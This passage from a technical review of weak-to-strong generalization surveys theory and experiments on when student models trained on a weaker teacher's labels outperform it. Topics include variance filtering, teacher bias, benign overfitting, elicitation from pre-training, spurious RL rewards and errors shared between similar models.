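The student inherits all of the teacher's variance in the dimensions they share, however many pseudo-labels it is trained on. In the dimensions that only the teacher uses, the variance is multiplied by d_S ÷ N, so it approaches zero as the number of pseudo-labels, N, grows.

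Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that identifies the brand of a car. One model might use the shape of the body and another the logo. If the teacher uses shape, the mistakes it makes because of its limited sample depend on details of the shape. Those mistakes have no pattern for a student that uses logos, so they act like random label noise and the student averages them out.

In their simulations, the teacher had 200 dimensions and the student 100. The formulas give these values for the student's variance as a share of the teacher's:

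| Shared dimensions | 1,000 pseudo-labels | 10,000 pseudo-labels | Unlimited pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 45.0% |

If the student has all of the teacher's features, d_both equals d_T and the variance does not fall. This matches the experiment by Burns and colleagues in which a linear student given every feature its teacher used hardly improved on the teacher.

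Dong and colleagues also compared the student with the same strong model trained directly on the n true labels used to train the teacher. With 90 shared dimensions, the student beat its teacher but not the directly trained model. With 10, it beat both for moderate n, but the directly trained model overtook it as n grew. Under the variance formulas alone, the student would have stayed ahead, so the teacher's bias must explain the reversal.

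These results require both models to represent the truth almost perfectly, so that variance makes up nearly all the error. When Dong and colleagues lowered the label noise until it was comparable to the models' bias, the student sometimes failed to beat its teacher. On a real task, estimating people's ages from photographs, PGR was again higher when the two models' features differed more.

For language models the condition may not hold. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen students on product reviews and found that bias was significantly larger than variance and dominated the students' loss. They also trained several teachers on separate parts of the data and averaged their labels. Students trained on the averaged labels had a lower loss than those with a single teacher, mainly because of lower variance, which suggests that students do inherit some of a single teacher's variance.

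### Teacher bias: what the teacher misses and the student could have learned

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed the gap between the student and its strong ceiling. Let y be the list of true labels for the student's training inputs, divided by the square root of their number. Then, for large samples,

average squared gap between student and ceiling ≈ ‖P_S (I − P_T) y‖².

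P_T keeps the part of the labels that the teacher can learn from its main features, so (I − P_T)y is the part the teacher misses. Applying P_S to this keeps only what the student could represent. The student therefore falls short of its ceiling by exactly the part of the labels that it could have learned but the teacher could not.

With a weight penalty of β, P keeps a fraction λ ÷ (λ + β) of a component with strength λ. If β is 0.1, P keeps 91% of a component with λ = 1 and 9% of one with λ = 0.01. A weight penalty therefore suppresses weak components much as stopping gradient flow early does, but the effect lasts however long training continues.

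This is compatible with the finding by Dong and colleagues that differences between the two models help, because the two results concern different parts of the representations. Features that only the teacher has are harmless, since the student cannot copy the noise in them. But if the task depends on features that only the student has, the student is at a disadvantage, because the teacher's labels may contain no information about them. The ideal teacher would have all the relevant features that the student has, and its errors would lie only in features that the student lacks.

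Xue and colleagues give an example in which a student fits every wrong label and still improves on its teacher. The true label y is a random number with variance 1. The student has a feature equal to y. The teacher's main feature is a blurred version, √0.6 × y + √0.4 × z, where z is unrelated noise with variance 1. The best the teacher can do is multiply this feature by √0.6, which gives

teacher's label = 0.6y + 0.49z.

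The teacher's error is 0.4² + 0.49² = 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. On new inputs, the student predicts 0.6y, because z is unrelated to the student's useful feature, and its error is 0.16. The misfit is 0.24, so the misfit inequality holds with equality here too. The student's predictions no longer contain the noise, but they are still too close to zero, like the teacher's.

On its training inputs, however, the student reproduces the teacher's labels almost perfectly, including the 0.49z. It uses a vast number of minor features that are pure noise to memorise whatever its useful feature cannot fit. This does little harm on new inputs, as in Oh and colleagues' run with 2,000 examples, so it is called benign overfitting. We have to measure misfit on new inputs because it would be close to zero on the training inputs.

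The result assumes that each model's representation divides cleanly into two sets of features, which may not be true of real networks. The main features must behave the same way in the sample as in the whole population, and the remaining ones must have almost no effect on new inputs.

Xue and colleagues tested how far the idea carries over by computing the size of P_S(I − P_T) from the models' internal representations, without using any labels for the task. They kept the student fixed and varied the teacher in three sets of experiments:

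| Student | Teachers | What they trained |
|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | a final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | a final layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | the whole model |

The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three sets of experiments. The third set used the models' activations before fine-tuning to approximate their representations, and the measure has settings that the experimenter must choose. A teacher that covers more of what the student can represent is usually also more accurate, so part of the correlation may reflect the teacher's accuracy. The experiments support using the measure to rank teachers for a given student, but not necessarily to predict how far the student will surpass them.

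### A student that makes up for its teacher's missing penalty

A student can also beat a teacher that has exactly the same features if the teacher's training was badly tuned. Moniri and Hassani studied this in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Every feature has a variance of 1, and the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction. For a teacher trained on noisy true labels, the penalty that gives the lowest error is

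best penalty = σ² × (number of features ÷ number of training examples).

They proved that a student trained with the same kind of penalty can beat its teacher only if the teacher's penalty was below this value.

Suppose the teacher has 500 features and 2,000 examples, with noise of variance 1, and the true weights have a total squared size of 1. The best penalty is 0.25, but the teacher uses none, so its error is 0.333, all of it variance. A student with unlimited pseudo-labels and a penalty of 1/3 multiplies the teacher's weights by 0.75. This shrinks the variance to 0.75² × 0.333 = 0.188 and adds a squared bias of 0.25² = 0.063, for a total error of 0.25. A teacher with the best penalty would have had an error of 0.236, so the student removes most of the excess error caused by the teacher's lack of a penalty.

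If the teacher already has the best penalty, further shrinkage adds more bias than it removes variance, so the student cannot gain.

The number of pseudo-labels also affects which penalties let the student outperform an under-regularised teacher. When the student has more labels than features, any sufficiently small positive penalty works. When it has fewer, the penalty may have to lie within an intermediate range, and for some teachers no penalty works. Moniri and Hassani explain that a student with too few labels has already lost some of the teacher's information, so it needs more regularisation to outperform the teacher.

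A student can beat even an optimally tuned teacher if the student's penalty suits the task better. Moniri and Hassani penalised the student's weights less along one direction, which represents something the student learned in pre-training. The advantage grows with the square of the correlation between this direction and the true weights. In simulations where the teacher had the best possible penalty, students with a weak correlation never beat the teacher, whatever their penalty, while students with a high correlation beat it over a range of penalties.

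The ordinary ridge result therefore depends on a flaw in the teacher's training, whereas this result depends on the student's prior knowledge. This difference may matter in practice, because plain weight penalties did not help in tests on language models.

### Benign overfitting: success or chance

In the work of Dong and colleagues and of Xue and colleagues, the student model differs from its teacher in what it can represent, which helps protect it from the teacher's errors. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a student without this protection, because it can represent its teacher exactly. The student fits every pseudo-label, with no regularisation penalty or early stopping. When many sets of weights fit the labels equally well, training picks the set with the smallest norm.

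The student has a small group of features with high variance and an enormous number with low variance, and the correct yes-or-no answer depends on a single high-variance feature. The teacher has a subset of these features, but the important ones stand out less. It trains on n true labels, and as n grows its accuracy falls towards 50%, the level of guessing, though it stays very slightly above that at any finite n.

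The student can exploit that slight edge. The teacher has learned a trace of the true feature buried under noise that is spread thinly over its many other features. High-variance features fit labels with smaller weights, so a preference for small weights favours the true feature. As pseudo-labels accumulate, the trace of signal adds up along that feature while the noise stays scattered. If R is the ratio of signal to noise in the student's output, then

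student accuracy = ½ + arctan(R) ÷ π,

which is 53% for R = 0.1, 75% for R = 1 and 97% for R = 10.

As the problem grows, R goes either to zero or to infinity, depending on the number of pseudo-labels. In one case that satisfies the theorem's conditions, the student has about n³ features. With n to n^1.5 pseudo-labels, its accuracy falls to chance, like its teacher's, but with n^1.5 to n^1.8 it becomes almost perfectly accurate.

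The sharp jump depends on the true answer lining up with exactly one of the student's high-variance features. Wu and Sahai expect the true answer to be spread over several features in practice, and the student's accuracy to move between two intermediate levels. The theorem also describes a limit, and in their simulations with 50 true labels, accuracy rose gradually with the number of pseudo-labels.

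More labels do not help indefinitely. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating its teacher once the pseudo-labels far outnumber the student's features, because the labels then contain enough information to recover the teacher's weights.

### Too few labels to copy the teacher

A student can improve on its teacher even without better features or a better training rule. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave teacher and student the same p features and trained both in the same way, without any penalty, until they fitted their labels exactly. Only the data differed, as the teacher had n noisy true labels and the student had m pseudo-labels.

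The student's weights start at zero, and training changes them only in directions that its inputs span. With 1,000 features and 300 inputs, the student copies the part of the teacher's weights that lies in a 300-dimensional space and leaves the other 700 dimensions at zero. Which dimensions it keeps is partly random, but it is more likely to keep directions in which the inputs vary a lot. If the truth lies mainly in those directions and much of the teacher's error lies elsewhere, the student discards more of the error than of the truth. With 1,000 inputs or more, it copies the teacher exactly and so does no better.

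This mechanism works only if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If they vary equally in every direction, the student shrinks the truth and the teacher's error by the same average factor, and Zeinalpour and Najafi find no gain. Uniform shrinkage did help in the example by Xu and colleagues, but only because their teachers' weights were almost entirely noise.

Zeinalpour and Najafi calculated when the mechanism works if the variance in the i-th direction is i^(−α), where a larger α means that variance falls off faster:

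| | A fixed, small number of pseudo-labels, low label noise | A fixed share of p pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| α between 1 and 2 | a single label makes the student worse than its teacher, but enough labels make it better | the student gains at any share below 100% |
| α between 2 and about 2.4 | the student never gains | the student gains only above a critical share |

In the first case, the student needs more pseudo-labels to outperform the teacher when the teacher's training labels are less noisy. With α = 1.5 and very little noise, halving the noise variance quadruples the number required. Less noise leaves less teacher error to remove, so the student must preserve more of the true signal to outperform the teacher. At higher noise levels, the student can outperform the teacher with very few pseudo-labels, do worse with more, and outperform it again with many.

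They also studied a student with more features than its teacher, using the linear random-feature model of Medvedev and colleagues but training the student to convergence. The number of pseudo-labels or the number of student features, whichever is smaller, determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. When there are fewer labels than features, the student improves on its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. When there are fewer features than labels, the student needs more than a minimum number of features to improve on its teacher, and additional labels only help. If both numbers exceed the number of dimensions in the data, the student copies its teacher exactly.

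If this account is right, gains should eventually disappear as pseudo-labels accumulate. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain point, more teacher-labelled examples made students overfit to the teacher and drove the gain towards zero. This finding agrees with the prediction but does not show that this mechanism is the cause, because a student that learns its teacher's errors late in training would show the same decline.

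### Faster improvement with more data

The results so far compare a student and teacher at a given amount of data. A scaling law describes how error falls as the amount of data n grows, often as a power such as error ∝ n^(−γ). Increasing the exponent γ matters more than reducing error by a constant factor. To cut its error tenfold, a model with γ = 0.25 needs 10,000 times as much data, while one with γ = 0.5 needs 100 times.

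Ildiz and colleagues had shown that in linear regression without a penalty, training on another model's labels can lower the error but cannot improve the exponent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, found that it can improve if teacher and student are random-feature models with a weight penalty. The outcome depends on how the teacher was trained:

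- If the teacher's penalty and size are optimal, the student cannot improve the exponent.
- If they are not optimal and variance dominates the teacher's error, the student can always improve it with the right penalty and number of features.
- If they are not optimal and bias dominates, the student can improve it in some settings.

In some cases the student's error falls with the best exponent that any method could guarantee, even though the teacher's error does not fall as its training data grows. A teacher that has fitted the noise in its training data may predict poorly, but the strong components of its predictions may still contain the truth, and a student with a suitable penalty can recover it.

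Wu and colleagues assume that each feature's strength and its importance for the task both decline as powers of the feature's rank. This lets one penalty separate truth from noise so efficiently. The student's penalty and size also have to suit the target function. The theorem shows that good values exist, but someone with only pseudo-labels would have no direct way to find them, as with the best time to stop training.

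### Features that the teacher lacks

All of these filters remove something from the teacher's labels, so a student that relies on the labels alone cannot learn what they omit. In the two-feature example, suppose the truth is (1, 1), the teacher has only the first feature and has learned (1, 0), and the student has both features. The student can copy the teacher exactly, so the misfit is zero and the student's error is 1, the same as the teacher's. With true labels, the student's error could have reached zero.

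A different group of researchers, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, made this limit explicit for linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. They split the student's error into three parts:

- The mismatch between the two models' features and the truth, which remains even with a perfectly trained teacher and student.
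- The noise that the student picks up from the teacher's imperfect training.
- The error from the student's own limited training.

A strong student improves on its teacher because it can filter out much of the noise in the teacher's labels. As the noise disappears, the student approaches the best function that the teacher's features allow, rather than the true function. If the teacher lacks features that the task needs, more pseudo-labels cannot close the gap between the two.

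How much a model covers also depends on how quickly its features decline in strength. After one pass through N examples with an initial step size of γ₀, training has mainly learned components whose strength exceeds

2 × ln N × log₂ N ÷ (γ₀ × N).

For a million examples and a step size of 0.1, this threshold is about 0.0055. If the i-th component has a strength of i^(−2), only the first 13 components exceed the threshold. If the strength is i^(−1.2), the first 76 do. A teacher whose features decline slowly in strength can therefore pass on more of the task from the same amount of data, provided it has those features.

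The cap also depends on the student's initial weights. In this analysis they are all zero, so the student learns everything about the task from the teacher's labels. A student that started with some weight on the second feature would not need the teacher to supply it, and might keep some of that weight after training on labels that carry no information about that feature.

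## What pre-training contributes: knowledge of the task, and errors shared with the teacher

If a student correctly answers questions where the labels contain no trace of the right answer, the answers must come from elsewhere, and for a language model the obvious source is pre-training. Burns and colleagues favoured this explanation from the start. They argued that a model that can write complicated code should already have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate that the task is to judge code, not teach the model how to do it. Getting a model to use knowledge it already has is called elicitation.

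A student model needs few labels to pick out a task it already knows, even if many of the labels are wrong. Suppose it already has 1,000 candidate rules for sorting inputs into two classes. One is the true rule, and each of the others agrees with it on half the inputs. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the true rule matches about 70% of them and each other rule matches about 50%. About 270 labels are enough to give the true rule a 99% chance of matching more of them than any other candidate.

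The calculation fails if the errors are systematic and the teacher's own rule is one of the 1,000 rules, because that rule matches every label. So elicitation works only if the true task is salient, meaning that the student represents it prominently, and more salient than the teacher's mistaken rule.

### Signs that the student already represents the task

The simplest way to check whether a pre-trained model already knows a task is to prompt it without fine-tuning. On seven of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on true labels with prompting using zero or five worked examples. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved drastically with scale, and for the largest models five examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. Accuracy was lower when the five examples carried the weak teacher's labels instead of true ones. For the largest students,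 though, prompting with five weakly labelled examples matched or beat plain fine-tuning on thousands of them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed, so it can only use information that is already accessible in those activations. Probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the weak labels before training the probe on true labels, the probe reached 78%, which closes 60% of that gap and is noticeably better than the weakly trained student's own answers.

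The true answer was easier to read from the student's activations after training on partly wrong labels than before, and it was partly recoverable even when the student's output repeated the teacher's mistake. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes an existing concept more salient, but doesn't prove it, because most of the weak labels were right and could have taught the model something new. The second probe also needs true labels, so it can only serve as a diagnostic.

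A language model may have seen the benchmark questions, or similar ones, during pre-training, so the knowledge in these tests could be unusually easy to elicit. The ImageNet experiment with AlexNet as the teacher avoids this objection. Its two student models were pre-trained with DINO, which learns from images without labels, so they had never been given the class names. Burns and colleagues froze the students and trained linear probes on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. The probes beat AlexNet by about four and eight points, so the students' features evidently grouped the photographs well enough for the probes to correct many of AlexNet's errors.

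If salience helps, then making a task more salient should raise PGR. Burns and colleagues tested this in reward modelling, where plain fine-tuning had done worst. Before fine-tuning the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, both good and bad, without indicating which replies people preferred. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the strong ceiling model got the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the best moment, which requires true labels to identify, PGR reached 30–40%. However, some of the replies came from people or from stronger models, so the text may have contained better examples than the student could have produced.

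If fine-tuning elicits knowledge the model already has, labels on easy examples should also be effective, since easy examples can identify a task as well as hard ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on true solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, often on puzzles much harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models often performed well after training on easy examples alone, though harder examples generally improved accuracy.

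### Two theories of the head start

Two theory papers from May 2026 try to identify what pre-training supplies. Both study a student that has to find one particular direction in a high-dimensional space.

In the model of Yao and colleagues, an input x is a list of d numbers and the true answer is f(v\*·x), so it depends only on how far x extends along a hidden direction v\*. The teacher applies the same f to a somewhat wrong direction. Let m be the correlation between the student's current direction and v\*, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. The function f is a difficult one, with no overall linear or quadratic trend. For such functions the pull of training towards v\* is proportional to

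m^(p − 1), with p at least 3.

In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction has a correlation of about 0.01 with v\*. With p = 3, the pull towards v\* is roughly 5,000 times weaker than at a correlation of 0.7, too weak to stand out from the random fluctuations of training. If the number of examples is only proportional to d, the student makes no progress, even when every label is correct.

Pre-training enters as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If that direction happens to be close to v\*, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the truth in spite of the teacher's errors. Yao and colleagues proved that its expected squared distance from v\* is then at most about

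A × (squared distance at the edge of the region) + (1 − A) × (training noise + 2φ²/μ²).

A starts at 1 and shrinks as training continues, φ is the most that the teacher's errors can deflect an update, and μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth. The student improves at first, then levels off at a floor that depends on its teacher. The proof only covers students that start close to v\*, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for three common choices of f, but in simulations the student could start as much as 50 degrees away.

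The theorem guarantees that the student beats a teacher that lies outside the region. For a teacher inside it, the same inequalities show that the teacher's squared distance from the truth is at most φ²/μ². This is below the floor in the student's bound, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the student does better.

Without pre-training, the student in this model fails to learn at all, so the failure is not specific to correcting the teacher's errors. The same may be partly true in the experiments on language models. Yao and colleagues took 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pre-training, and trained each on preference labels from a model of about a billion parameters. Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia versions failed to beat their teacher. Later ones improved until accuracy levelled off. But the early versions might not have beaten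 the teacher even with true labels, in which case there was no gap to recover.

The students' accuracy closely followed that of a linear probe on the same version of the model, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness data. Probe accuracy predicted success better than pre-training loss did. Some of this correlation comes from the setup, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen activations. Yao and colleagues accept that students can gain without pre-training in some settings, as the random-feature networks of Medvedev and colleagues do, but they claim that pre-training is the main thing that makes the gain reliable in language models.

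A student may also start with a rough idea of where to look. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write the true reward for a chatbot's reply as a sum over K tasks,

r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x),

where each task has its own hidden direction θ. For each task the student has a group of units and knows a subspace of s dimensions that contains the direction, with s much smaller than d. It does not know the direction itself. The teacher is a small network that has specialised in one task.

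The student generates its own inputs, nearly all of them inside the relevant subspace, and the teacher scores them. If the task's function is symmetric around zero, a nonlinear transformation of the scores makes the pull towards θ proportional to m instead of m^(p − 1). Together, these let the student find θ with on the order of s^1.5 examples, however large d is. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the relevant units reached a correlation of about 0.95 with θ after 10,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same network on the true reward, with inputs drawn from all 1,024 dimensions, had not converged after 20 million examples.

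Awano and Suzuki also examined whether the student keeps its other skills. With self-generated inputs, units for a second, related task kept a correlation of about 1.0 with their own direction. Ordinary fine-tuning moved many of these units towards the new task, and their correlation with its direction reached about 0.8 before the new task's own units had learned it. The paper also proves that this forgetting occurs whenever two tasks are more alike than random directions in the subspace would be.

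The comparison favours the weak teacher more than it should, because the two runs differ in their inputs and in how the labels were transformed, as well as in who supplied the labels. Under the theorem, the student's alignment error cannot fall below the teacher's, so the student does not beat the teacher at the teacher's speciality. It does better overall only because it learns the new task and keeps its other skills. The paper therefore explains how a weak teacher could elicit a skill with little loss of other skills, but not how a student could reach a PGR above zero on the task in the labels. It does suggest an explanation for the reward-modelling result, which is that training on the conversations' text may concentrate the student on the relevant subspace. However, the same step might pull other units into that subspace and put their skills at risk.

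### When the labels overwrite what the student knew

If the student already knows the task, fine-tuning it on a weaker model's answers could damage that knowledge. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain fine-tuning does cause this damage.

In their account, a strong model is a mixture of many concepts, such as the personas it could adopt. The teacher's answers come from the right concept but get the details wrong. Their running example is a chatbot learning to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon-7B answered in convincing pirate speech that it was John Wayne, but the actor was Paul Newman. The student should learn the pirate style from such answers without learning the factual errors.

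Fine-tuning cannot separate the two in this model. Let η measure how strongly training holds the student near its original state. Somerstep and colleagues proved that the student's expected error is at least

[1/(1 + η)]² × (teacher's squared bias) + [η/(1 + η)]² × (original model's squared bias),

plus a third term that is never negative. With η = 0 the student inherits the teacher's whole bias. A large η keeps the student as it was, so it never learns the persona. No value in between removes both biases. The result rules out full recovery and still leaves room for some gain on the teacher: with equal biases and η = 1, the two terms shown add up to half of either one.

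Their remedy is to have the strong model rewrite the labels before it trains on them. They put some of the teacher's answers into its prompt as examples, have it answer each question itself, and fine-tune it on the new answers. GPT-3.5 inferred the style from the examples and named the right actor, still in pirate speak. In the theory, the prompt examples work like the labels that pick one rule out of 1,000. The weight on each wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate proportional to the square of the overlap between the teacher's function and the true one, so a teacher with an overlap of 0.6 needs 2.25 times as many examples as one with 0.9.

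This argument assumes that the correct concept is the only one the strong model already has that resembles the teacher's flawed function. A critic could well reject that assumption. A model that has read a great deal of confident nonsense might also have a concept that matches the teacher's errors, and the teacher's examples could then lead it to use that concept instead of the correct one.

Somerstep and colleagues used four small chat models as teachers and had GPT-4o grade content and style separately, each out of 10. Plain fine-tuning taught the style but cut the content score far below that of the model without fine-tuning, and the loss was larger when the teacher's content was worse. Refinement mostly avoided this loss. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style after training on refined labels from Llama 2. When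 GPT-3.5 learned from Llama 2's raw answers and GPT-4o-mini then learned from GPT-3.5's, the scores were 3.8 and 8.4.

In mathematics, training GPT-3.5 on raw solutions from any of three small teachers did not improve its performance and often reduced it substantially. Training it on refined solutions did improve its performance. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either kind of solution.

Much of the apparent contradiction between these findings and those of Burns and colleagues comes from the baseline. Burns and colleagues asked whether the student beats its teacher. Somerstep and colleagues require the student to beat its own performance before training on the weak labels, which is a harder test for a capable chat model. The labels also differ. A yes-or-no label can be wrong in only one way, but a student trained on written answers can copy the whole text, including its factual errors. Somerstep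 and colleagues' baseline seems more informative for students that are already well ahead of their teachers before this training.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

According to the elicitation account, the labels only need to indicate a task that the student can already perform. If so, the labels may hardly matter, and any training at all might bring out much of the gain. An experiment in reinforcement learning appeared to show this.

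In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those with correct final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correctness check with progressively worse substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It scored 49.4% before this training.

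| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer written inside the requested box | +13.8 |

The second and third rows used pseudo-labels. For the third, Shao and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded solutions that reached that answer. The model still gained 24 points, even though every label was wrong. They suggest that this happened because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward went to largely sound reasoning, and because a solution had to reach a legible answer to earn any reward.

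Neither explanation works for the coin-toss rewards. For those, the researchers pointed to this particular model's tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65% of its solutions even though it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Under random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, just under half the gain. A prompt that made the model begin by saying it would use Python added 15 points without any training.

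Other model families either did not write code in their solutions or did worse when they did. OLMo2-7B wrote no code and improved substantially only with correct rewards. A fine-tuned version of it used code in 98% of its solutions, but its accuracy was 21% with code and 40% without. The Python prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by more than 21 points.

Random rewards can reinforce a model's existing habits, according to Shao and colleagues, because the training algorithm limits how far each update can move a word's probability. It ignores updates that would push the probability too far from its previous value, usually 20% either way. A word with a probability of 0.9 can never rise by 20%, because probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the limit never blocks an increase, but it does block decreases below 0.72. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and likely words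 tend to become more likely. When the researchers switched the limit off, the steady gain in accuracy disappeared, and accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

Later work has disputed how much ability there was to elicit. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in several such papers, including this one, with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. If a better prompt would have given a higher starting score, part of the apparent gain came from the model learning to answer in the expected form. Shao and colleagues had themselves noticed that the model was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score.

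Memorisation may account for more. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to figures collected in the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave stable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) concludes from the model's internal workings that spurious rewards make it switch to retrieving stored answers. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points and that true labels were clearly better. They had earlier spoken of surfacing useful reasoning, but the 2026 revision of their abstract warns that such gains may not "reflect genuine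 capability improvements".

Memorisation cannot fully explain these gains, however. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the safety limit mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are and carries no useful signal. *Checking the Checkers* reports that some models outside the Qwen family also gained from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines whether the prompt supplies the information about the task that random rewards lack. Its experiments trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the random string.

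That last result applies to weak-to-strong training too, where the student can infer a good deal about the task from the inputs before it sees any labels. The analogy is otherwise loose. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own solutions, so a meaningless reward can still strengthen something it does well. In supervised fine-tuning the label is the target, and a student that fitted coin-toss labels would end up at 50% accuracy. When Burns and colleagues changed which labels were wrong but kept label accuracy fixed, the students' results also differed greatly, which could not happen if the labels hardly mattered. Testing the student with a good prompt before fine-tuning is a sensible control, because a gain over the teacher is better evidence of learning from the labels if the student did not already show it.

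### Mistakes that teacher and student share

Pre-training can also give the student the same misconceptions as its teacher, since the two models may have been pre-trained on much of the same text. When the student is already inclined to make the teacher's mistake, training on the teacher's labels does not correct it.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so its measure discounts the agreement expected by chance:

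similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If a student is 75% accurate before training on questions with two choices, its teacher is 79% accurate, and their errors are independent, they would agree on 0.75 × 0.79 + 0.25 × 0.21 = 64.5% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.645) ÷ (1 − 0.645) = 0.44. The full measure uses the models' probabilities and also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

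In this example, the two models are both wrong on 13% of the questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 5%. A student that settled every disagreement correctly, and kept its answer wherever the two models agreed, would reach 87% accuracy with the shared errors in this example and 95% with independent errors.

The researchers trained three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four teachers of 1 to 3 billion, on 15 of the language tasks used by Burns and colleagues. The loss included the term that rewards confident answers. Average accuracies were as follows:

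| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student's model trained on true labels (strong ceiling) | 86.3% |
| Either the strong ceiling model or the teacher is right | 89.2% |

The less similar the teacher and the untrained student were on a task, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this is because a student far behind its teacher has more to gain and is also less similar to it. After allowing for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% of the total variation for the raw correlation. The researchers claim only a correlation. To show that similarity is the cause, someone would have to make a model's errors less like another's without changing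 its accuracy, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

The same experiment directly tests whether labels only elicit what the student already knows. The researchers sorted the test questions by whether the teacher and the strong ceiling model got them right. Where the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time, and those correct answers must come from its own knowledge. Where the teacher was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. The paper attributes these correct answers to knowledge passed from teacher to student. That probably explains some of them, but 42.2% is probably too high an estimate, because a second copy of the strong model trained on true labels would not make exactly the same mistakes as the first and would also get some of these questions right.

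On the training questions, the student did about equally well in the two groups. It leaned towards what it had known before only on new questions. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from elicitation, with some from real teaching. The usual strong ceiling is not a true upper limit, because a student that perfectly combined its own knowledge with its teacher's would reach 89.2%.

Dong and colleagues similarly found that, in linear models, a student reproduces less of its teacher's error when the two represent the task differently. Such differences may be becoming less common. One study compared each of 130 language models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, using two sets of difficult questions. Mistakes overlapped more among more accurate models, even after accounting for the overlap their accuracy would imply. The trend was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow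 instructions. Question difficulty explained little of it, and using a different network architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

Similarity between models also biases labels when the teacher grades answers. Nine language models graded free-text answers from other models, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The errors in such labels are systematic, and a student from the same family as the teacher is the least likely to depart from them.

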